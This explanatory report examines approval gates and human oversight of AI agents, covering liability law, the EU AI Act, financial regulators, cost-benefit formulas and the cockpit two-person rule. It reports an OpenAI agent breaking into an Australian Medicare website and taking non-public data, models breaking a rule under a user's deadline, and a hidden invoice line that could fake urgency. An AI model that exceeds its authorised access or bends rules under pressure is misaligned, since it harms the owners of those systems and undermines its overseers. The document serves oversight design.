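People want to know who was responsible for three different reasons: to repair the damage, to learn from it and to assign blame.

To repair the damage, the shop first needs to know the exact action and its outcome, so that it can ask the right customer to return $432. Knowing which agent issued the refund helps the shop find other refunds that may be wrong and stop new ones. If the log lists everything under the employee's name, the shop has to separate the agent's refunds from the employee's before it can do either.

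Naming the agent is most useful for learning, provided the name includes the version. The shop can then give that version the same email a hundred times and see how often the extra zero appears. Recording only "the refunds agent" is much less useful if the shop has changed the model twice since the error.

Naming the agent in the record does little to settle who is to blame. An agent can't repay the $432 or be ashamed of the mistake, and its name may distract from the people who could have prevented it. One of them connected the agent to the refund system, and another decided it could work without a price check. A manager may also have given the supervisor hundreds of refunds to approve that morning.

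The supervisor is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the approval. Blaming them is fair only if they had the time to check the refund, the information to spot the error and the freedom to refuse. If an organisation sends one person 2,000 requests a day, the name on each approval mostly shows who was on duty. Blame can also make it harder to learn from mistakes, since people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know.

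### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June it got into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data.

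| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a vulnerability | 88 |
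| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |

The agent needed no account or password, so Services Australia had no log-in to trace. OpenAI had its own records, but its staff found the breach only when they reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. With an approval gate, someone sees an action before it happens, whereas a log may go unread for weeks. NIST's project wouldn't yet help an agency in this position, because the intruder was an outside agent.

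The delay did the most harm by holding up the repair. Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about, and anyone else who found it during those 12 weeks could have used it. The agency most needed to know how the agent got in. OpenAI explained this in an email and said it had found no sign of access to patients' records. But it sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

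The fact that the intruder was an agent greatly affected what could be learned from the incident. It raised questions about how OpenAI tests its models and what it lets them access, whereas a human intruder would have raised questions about motive. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and apologised for that and for how it had responded.

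The Australian government directed its response at OpenAI and other AI companies, and did not try to blame the agent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, though he described the direct effects as minor. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The threat of a penalty would give companies a reason to search their logs sooner, and owners of damaged systems a chance to repair them before someone else gets in.

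## Does a required approval protect an organisation in law?

An approval gate can affect who bears a loss, even if the organisation declined to use it. In March 2010, thieves used an employee's stolen log-in to send $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri firm that held money for property sales. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered a rule requiring two people to approve each wire transfer, but Choice Escrow had declined it in writing. In 2014 a federal appeal court ruled that the firm had to bear the loss.

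US law normally makes a bank refund a wire transfer that its customer didn't authorise. The customer bears the loss instead if the bank followed, in good faith, a security procedure that was "commercially reasonable" for that customer. BancorpSouth avoided a $440,000 loss partly because the court took into account the four-eyes rule that the bank had offered.

### Evidence of reasonable care

In most lawsuits about carelessness, courts ask whether the organisation took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in its position would have taken. In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. If a $5 check lowers the chance of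 losing a $4 million payment by 0.01 percentage points, P × L is $400, so a bank would struggle to justify skipping the check.

Courts rarely have such exact figures, and they also consider what others in the same trade do. An approval gate is useful evidence on both points because it shows that the organisation recognised the risk, spent money to reduce it and did what its competitors do.

However, reasonable care isn't always a defence. An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, no matter how good its procedures were. An approval gate may help the employer deal with a regulator, or reduce a penalty, without protecting it from an injured customer's claim.

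### Controls over company accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess every year whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. Larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls.

Section 404 doesn't mention the four-eyes rule, but a company that let one employee add suppliers, pay them and reconcile the account would struggle to show that it could prevent or detect a false entry. Under the rules that implement the section, a company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a significant error in the accounts. Management can't call the controls effective while such a weakness exists, even if every figure turns out to be right, so a missing approval gate can cause legal trouble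 before any money is lost.

Auditors check both that a gate exists and that it works. They might pick 25 payments from the year and ask for evidence that someone reviewed each one. In 2013 the board that regulates US auditors warned them that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor also needs to know what the approver compared and what happened when something didn't match. A company whose AI agent prepares accounting entries should expect the same questions about whoever approves them.

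### Senior managers in UK finance

UK financial law makes individuals answerable for controls. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime assigns regulated activities to named people, who must take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches. The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

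A supplier's written assurance may not be enough. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to check that they were justified.

How this duty applies to AI is less certain. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after successful tests, despite advisers' warnings that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but it fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but considers the point open to dispute.

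If the tool handled 10,000 customers, it would fail 500 of them. An approval gate would strengthen the manager's case if reviewers saw the decisions most likely to be wrong and could reverse them. If two overworked reviewers had approved all 10,000 decisions, the regulator could reasonably ask how many of the 500 failures they had found.

### The standard of care in medicine

English courts have held since *Bolam* in 1957 that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges have been able to reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. US courts also rely heavily on expert witnesses to establish what competent practitioners do.

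A safety step therefore gains legal weight as more hospitals adopt it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has required the pause before surgery since 2004. If a surgeon skipped it and operated on the wrong knee, few experts would defend the omission.

The legal case for compulsory double checks of medicines is weaker because hospitals disagree about them. A hospital that dropped them could cite the Michigan children's hospital that returned to single checks and the British trusts that plan to do the same. Its defence would be more convincing if it had written down its reasons before anyone was hurt.

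The injured patient must also prove that the missing check made a difference. In an English case reported in 1969, a hospital doctor refused to see a night watchman who had been vomiting after drinking tea, and the watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The court found that the hospital had been careless but dismissed his widow's claim, because treatment would have come too late. A hospital could similarly argue that a double check wouldn't have caught the error, though it would then be admitting to the court that its own safety rule was ineffective. It could cite the Sydney study, in which error rates were almost the same with and without a double check.

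### When staff don't follow the rule

A rule that staff ignore can leave an organisation worse off than no rule. Someone who sues a hospital normally has to show what reasonable care required. If the hospital's policy demands an independent double check, the patient's lawyer can quote it. Many US courts accept internal policies as evidence, though breaking one usually doesn't prove negligence by itself. The Sydney hospital required independent checks, but observers saw them for only 1% of the doses that needed one, which would be hard to defend under cross-examination.

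Ignored warnings cause the same problem. In May 2009, thieves took about $589,000 over several days from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine, and Patco's bank recovered or blocked about $243,000 of it. The bank's software had given the payments unusually high risk scores, but nobody at the bank was reviewing the scores. The bank could therefore hardly argue that the fraud was impossible to spot, and in 2012 an appeal court ruled that its security procedure was not commercially reasonable.

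An organisation's reputation for careful controls can also count against it in court, because outsiders may assume that its mistakes were intentional. When Citigroup sued the Revlon lenders who had refused to return their share of its mistaken payment, the trial judge found that they had good reason to think the payment was intentional. He considered it "borderline irrational" to suspect such a sophisticated bank of that error. The appeal court overturned his decision more than a year later.

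A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify its financial reports, and a wilfully false certification can carry up to 20 years in prison. If they know that approvers sign without reading but still report that the controls work, they may be misleading investors as well as losing the company money.

This gives organisations a reason to write vague policies. A rule that calls for approval "where appropriate" gives an opponent little to quote, but the organisation also has little to show a regulator. It is safer to find out whether staff can follow the rule, and to change it openly if they can't.

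### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14*, which the European Commission has published online, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

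Article 14 of the EU AI Act usually requires less than an approval gate. A person who watches a system and can halt it may satisfy the article without approving each action. But they must be able to use that power in practice. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, argues that authority is the condition organisations most often fail to meet. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, the overseer doesn't really have the authority to overrule the system.

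Article 14(5) does create an approval gate for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd to a list. If a stadium's system identifies a visitor as a banned fan, staff may not act on the match until two or more people have each checked it separately and agreed that it is right. Those people must be competent, trained and authorised to make that judgement. Nowhere else does the Act say how many people must confirm a result.

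The Act's preamble bases the rule on the serious consequences of a wrong match. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. Even if neither sees the other's answer, both start from the system's proposed match, so both could wrongly confirm it if a visitor closely resembles the banned fan.

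EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception covers some of the cases where a second person could matter most, because a mistaken arrest or deportation can be far worse than a mistaken refusal at a stadium gate. The argument for the exception is that police and border staff may have to act before a second qualified person is available.

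None of this applies yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed most high-risk duties from their original date of 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes. Article 14, including the two-person rule, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish their work. Developers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

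It isn't clear how anyone will test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective the overseers are. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether that person would press the button in time.

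### When human involvement is meaningful

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits decisions that no person really makes. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

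Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. Human involvement has to be meaningful, which means that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam decided that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act.

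The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said it made no decision, the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked, and the woman would have had no effective way to challenge either.

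The ruling means that a decision may not count as human even if a person signs it off. If a bank's agent recommends refusing a loan and staff almost always agree, the recommendation may count as the decision. The court didn't say how much influence is too much. A high rate of agreement is suspicious, but it could also mean that the recommendations are good. The bank therefore needs other evidence that staff use their own judgement, such as cases in which they found new facts and changed the result.

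These laws cover only some of what an AI agent might do.

| What the agent does | Main EU rule on human involvement | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a company's invoices | Usually neither Article 14 nor Article 22, so ordinary duties of care and control matter most | Already |
| Decides whether a person gets a loan | GDPR Article 22, then also Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 since 2018, Article 14 from 2 December 2027 |
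| Matches faces in a crowd to a list | Article 14(5), with two people to confirm each match | From 2 December 2027 |

The $4 million machinery payment therefore normally falls outside the rules that most explicitly require human oversight of AI. A bank has to look mainly to financial regulation to find out whether its payment agent needs an approver.

### What financial regulators expect

The UK has chosen to apply its existing duties to AI, and the FCA doesn't plan any extra AI rules. The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail financial services. According to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Mills Review concluded in July that the existing framework was sound but would come under pressure as AI systems gained more autonomy.

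Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations before deciding. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what it does within agreed limits. The review recommends that the FCA's own supervisory AI should go no further than the approver stage, which would leave people responsible for its key decisions.

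Freshfields explains that, under the review, firms should decide which actions need approval, what reviewers should see and how to record their objections. Having a person in the process isn't treated as a safeguard in itself. These decisions should depend on the risk and on whether anyone can reverse the action. By that standard, the case for requiring approval is much stronger for an irrevocable $4 million wire than for a change to a customer's mailing preferences.

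Uncertain liability can also create gates that have little to do with catching errors. If a firm can't tell who would pay for a loss caused by another company's agent, it is likely, according to the review, to demand confirmation from a person at every step. A clear contract about who bears the loss might make some of those approvals unnecessary.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is its most direct statement on AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible, whether the firm built or bought the system. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, its risks and how to control them, including under stress. The FCA doesn't require a person to approve every action.

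Firms must also prepare for customers who use agents of their own. A bank has to work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, highlights the question of whether a firm should accept a payment ordered by an agent at all. Customers' use of agents affects the check that the wire room relies on most, which is contacting the customer to confirm a payment. If the customer's agent replies, it may be the same agent that ordered the payment.

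Lawyers disagree with the FCA about how clear its expectations are. In January, a parliamentary committee asked it to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on what senior managers must do about AI. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including in governance and accountability. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports Rundle's view that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, however, warned against adding rules and guidance before regulators understood the technology well enough.

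Both have a point. Detailed rules could force banks to keep approvals that soon become pointless, but a manager who doesn't know what "reasonable steps" means may add approvals just to protect themselves.

US regulators also start from existing duties. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires them to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the rules. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, lists AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the process, how to limit what agents can do and how to track their actions. Like the FCA, it leaves the choice of approval gates to the firm.

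FDIC examiners already check that different staff originate and approve wire transfers, so a US bank whose AI agent originates them should expect to explain who approves them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the OCC, said that people need three things to challenge a model's results effectively: incentives to find problems, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to get them fixed. Many people who approve AI agents' requests have only one or two of these.

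### Who answers for what an agent does

An organisation can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused the claim because its actual policy didn't allow applications after travel.

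Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to an agent that promised a refund or sent a payment.

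California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI didn't cause it or that someone else was partly at fault. A bank could therefore use its approval gate as evidence of reasonable care, but it couldn't argue that the agent alone was responsible because the agent had acted without approval.

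### Blaming the nearest person

If an AI agent can't be held legally responsible, an organisation may blame the person who approved its action. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

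One of her examples is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

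The case supports Elish only in part. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so she had failed at a task she could have performed. But they criticised Uber too, for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. The driver had no control over those company choices.

Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how well people do this. The research suggested that people mostly can't perform the tasks the policies give them. Green concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and help to legitimise flawed systems, because officials can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it.

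In some tests, approvers miss most dangerous requests, which strengthens Green's argument. He would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it could go ahead. He doesn't want governments simply to remove the human overseer.

### Someone the law can question

The reply to Elish and Green is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and the agent can't. A court can't put an agent under oath, take away its licence or make it pay compensation. A company can pay, but it can explain itself only through people. A named approver can describe what the screen showed, why the payment looked right and whether anyone pressured them to approve it. If the company removes the approver, an injured customer may find that each person involved knew only a small part of what happened.

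A court or regulator can question the manager who chose the agent, the administrator who set its limits and the executive who decided how many approvers to hire, as well as the approver. This argument goes too far if it leaves the others out. Under the Senior Managers Regime, those with power over the system are supposed to answer for it. In the TSB case, the PRA fined the chief information officer, who could have demanded better evidence from the supplier.

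The reply is right when the approver had a real choice. Suppose a bank's approver handles 40 payments a day, sees the account number on file beside the one the agent proposes, and can refuse without asking anyone. If the approver releases $4 million even though the numbers differ, it is fair to ask why, and the answer may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

Elish is right when the approver had no such choice. If the bank gives each of two people 1,000 requests a day and shows them only the agent's summary, they can't prevent most errors. Questioning them about the workload is still useful, but whoever set it is mainly to blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed its instructions will matter. An overseer could follow every instruction and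 still have no time to do the job, so investigators should look at the instructions too.

Green's objection applies earlier, when an organisation is deciding whether to use the agent. If the bank's main argument for letting an unreliable agent make large payments is that someone will approve them, it should have to show how many bad payments that person catches. The bank could test this by planting errors. The results would either give a regulator a specific reason to trust the gate or show the bank that it needed a better control before a customer's lawyer asked for the figures.

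## When is a gate worth its cost?

Once a bank has measured how many bad payments its approvers catch, it can estimate what each approval is worth. An approval gate pays for itself if

p × c × L > R + D

Here p is the chance that a proposed action is bad, c is the share of bad actions the gate catches, and L is the loss from a bad action that goes ahead. R is the cost of reviewing one action, and D is the cost of delaying it.

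Suppose one payment in 10,000 is bad, approvers catch 40% of the bad ones, and each one they miss costs the bank $5 million. Each approval then saves an average of 0.0001 × 0.4 × $5,000,000, or $200. If a bad payment costs only $1,000, the approval saves 4 cents. If five minutes of an approver's time costs $5, the approval saves more than it costs only when a bad payment would lose more than $125,000.

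Delay can cost more than the approver's time does. If the bank has to pay customers 5% a year in compensation for late payments, delaying a $5 million payment costs it $685 a day, or about $29 an hour. An approval worth $200 is then worth more than the delay only if it comes within about seven hours.

The bank should also count only the bad payments the approver catches that cheaper checks would miss. If software already blocks 90% of bad payments, the approval is worth $20 instead of $200. It may be worth even less, since the bad payments that get past the software are probably harder to spot.

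All these figures depend on p, which is hard to estimate when bad actions are rare. A record of 10,000 clean payments is consistent with a rate of one in a million or nearly three in 10,000, so requiring approval for a $5 million payment could be worth $2 or about $600. The formula also treats one loss of $5 million the same as 5,000 losses of $1,000, although the single loss could bankrupt a small company. For its largest payments, an organisation may do better to decide how much it could afford to lose at once and keep a gate on anything above that amount.

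### When the organisation can undo the action

The loss is smaller if the organisation can reverse the action. If the bank can usually recover 90% of a mistaken $5 million payment, L falls to $500,000 and the approval is worth $20. Moving the same sum between two of a customer's own accounts by mistake might cost $50 of staff time to put right, so approving that transfer would be worth a fifth of a cent.

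A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time. A company that keeps deleted files for 30 days can't restore a folder deleted early in the quarter if nobody looks for it until the end. Some harm is also immediate. A hospital that publishes a patient's record by accident can take it down, but it can't make people forget what they read.

Sometimes an organisation can make an action reversible instead of requiring approval for it. Payment software could hold each transfer for two hours and let any of several employees cancel it, or an agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them. A hold takes no approver's time unless someone sees a problem, but it only helps if someone is checking the held transfers.

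### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that bad actions are equally common with and without the gate. If the gate deters fraud, removing it would raise p, so the formula understates the gate's value. If bad payments would rise from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 without the gate, the average loss on a $5 million payment would be $1,500. With the gate, it is $300, because approvers miss 60% of the bad payments. The gate is therefore worth $1,200, six times the earlier figure. If the gate makes people careless, the formula overstates its value.

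The value of attribution is harder to estimate. An organisation shouldn't count all of it as a benefit of the gate, because a log can record who did what at much lower cost. The gate adds a named person who agreed to the action beforehand.

A legal duty can settle the question before anyone does the arithmetic, as the EU's two-person rule for face matching will from December 2027.

### Software teams and outside approval

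Some of the best-known evidence against approval gates comes from software teams. Many large companies send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee that decides whether they can go live. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey report from a Google-owned research programme, looked at how teams with this kind of approval performed.

In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. However, it found that extra approvals were associated with slower, larger and less frequent releases, which it linked to more failures.

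Large releases are harder to repair. If each change has a 1% chance of failing, a monthly release of 50 changes has a 39% chance of containing at least one bad change, and the team has to search all 50 to find it. A team that releases the same changes one at a time will make as many mistakes on average, but it will usually know which change to undo.

The survey can't show that outside approval caused the poor performance. DORA judges teams partly by how quickly and how often they release software, so a slow approval process lowers a team's rating almost by definition. Companies with unreliable systems may also be more likely to set up an approval board.

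The report is also unclear about what earlier research found. It says heavyweight approvals were "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would normally mean fewer failures, but the next paragraph says the research found no such benefit. A passage from the programme's 2018 book, also called *Accelerate*, supports the second reading. The passage, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports no correlation between outside approval and failed changes, and calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

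DORA still recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. This review is an approval gate and separates duties. DORA objects to approvers who are too far from the work to understand it. A clear process also seems to help, since respondents who had one were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

UK financial firms have had similar trouble with these boards. The FCA reviewed more than a million changes that firms made to their live systems in 2019. It found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and that some rejected none (summarised in HSF Kramer, 2021). A board that never rejects a change may still do some good if teams prepare more carefully for it, but it will struggle to identify a failure it prevented.

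However, the review doesn't support removing controls in general. According to the FCA, failed changes caused a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harmed consumers and markets, and firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Software changes are also easier to reverse than wire transfers, so this evidence is a poor guide to how wire transfers should be controlled.

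### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines adopted one gate in a hurry, dropped it two years later and may now bring it back. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would come in.

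The United States already had such a rule. Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015) reports that Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, adopted it shortly after its chief executive called it unnecessary.

EASA left the decision to airlines' own risk assessments after a survey on how well the recommendation was working, which it summarised in May 2016 (EASA, 2016). Germany's airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. Their association said that it did not increase security and created other risks (DW, *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, 2017). Ynet reported that one of these was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door". Swiss International Air Lines also dropped the rule (Swissinfo, *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule*).

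The main drawback of this gate was that it could help hijackers. Airlines have reinforced cockpit doors to keep them out, and bringing in a flight attendant means more movement through the door. So the airlines had to compare the chance that a lone pilot would crash the plane with the chance that an attacker would get in during the changeover. Both are so small that we can't reliably tell which is larger, even from millions of safe flights. It was also unclear how much the flight attendant would help. They could open the door for the captain, but might not be able to overpower a pilot determined to crash.

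EASA changed its position in a revised bulletin dated 18 May 2026, which again recommends having two authorised people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach (EASA, 2026). This time, its stated aim is to prevent a loss of control if a pilot becomes incapacitated while alone. In February 2024, for example, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the plane flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control.

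The same gate probably works much better for this second purpose. A flight attendant doesn't need to know how to fly to see that a pilot has collapsed, and an unconscious pilot won't stop anyone from opening the door. Pilots also fall ill far more often than they crash on purpose. The German airlines seem to have judged the rule mainly as a security measure, so they may have been right about security but still given up a useful safeguard for when a pilot falls ill.

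### Emergency overrides

Cockpit doors also have an emergency override. Crew outside can enter a code that unlocks the door after a short delay if nobody inside responds. But a pilot inside can block the override with a switch, in case a hijacker has forced someone to reveal the code. So the override works if the pilot inside has collapsed, but not if the pilot wants to keep everyone out.

In an office or hospital, an emergency override usually lets someone act without the normal approval and requires a review afterwards. Many hospital record systems have "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor treating an unconscious patient open a restricted record by giving a reason. The system logs the access, and privacy staff later check whether the emergency was real.

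An override makes sense when waiting is very expensive. Suppose an online shop loses $10,000 a minute while its checkout is down, and an approver would take 15 minutes to respond to a proposed repair. The delay would cost $150,000. If the repair has a 1% chance of doing another $1 million of damage, and the approver would catch 40% of bad repairs, the approval would save only $4,000 on average.

A later review can still deter misuse and show who acted, though it can't undo the damage. It also shows how often staff use the override. If they use it every week, the normal process is probably too slow. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. DORA advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergency changes too.

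Overrides are more dangerous for large payments, because fraudsters often invent emergencies and a review the next morning won't recover $5 million. A bank can instead keep a backup approver on call in case the first doesn't respond, as AWS suggests for higher-risk changes.

An AI agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency itself. Someone can hide a line in an invoice to make a payment look urgent, and in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, a user's deadline was enough to make most models break a rule. A bank could let its agent hold a suspicious payment without approval, since staff can release it later, but allow only a named person to use the override.

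### What organisations do with AI agents in 2026

Much current advice on AI agents bases approval requirements on the type of action and where it takes place. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. In the table, staging is a test copy of the system and production is the live one.

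| What the agent wants to do | Development | Staging | Production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to apply it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

The restrictions increase with the likely loss, in line with the formula. To delete a live program, an agent must propose the change for a person to review. Each approval covers one exact action and expires. If the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same fault, the software stops it and calls a person.

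Under the scheme, a good record does not exempt an agent from approval, so one that has made 10,000 faultless changes in production still needs approval for the next. The scheme is one independent researcher's proposal, not official Kubernetes policy. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works and accepts that it leaves a risk of approval fatigue.

Amazon's practice is harder to establish. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers there would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, after several outages on the company's shopping site. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need this sign-off, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice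 based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

Internal documents that reporters saw suggest that Amazon was more worried than this. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, says that one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the outages. A senior vice-president told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

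After outages, Amazon required extra approvals and documentation for 90 days on about 335 critical systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon had reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one of the outages.

Both accounts can be true if the extra approvals depended on the system an engineer was changing and not on whether the engineer had used AI. Basing approvals on the system would also be the better rule, because a broken checkout loses the same number of orders whoever wrote the faulty code, and a rule for AI-assisted changes gives engineers a reason to hide that they used AI.

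An earlier incident involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. GeekWire reports that Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one cloud service in December 2025, but blamed misconfigured access rights and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, it says it responded by adding a gate, making peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

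Some banks restrict agents more severely. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have limited or blocked outside agents that act for customers. The banks say they struggle to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent's actions. An approval gate wouldn't solve this, because the bank can't be sure the customer is the one approving. The restrictions don't apply to agents the banks run themselves.

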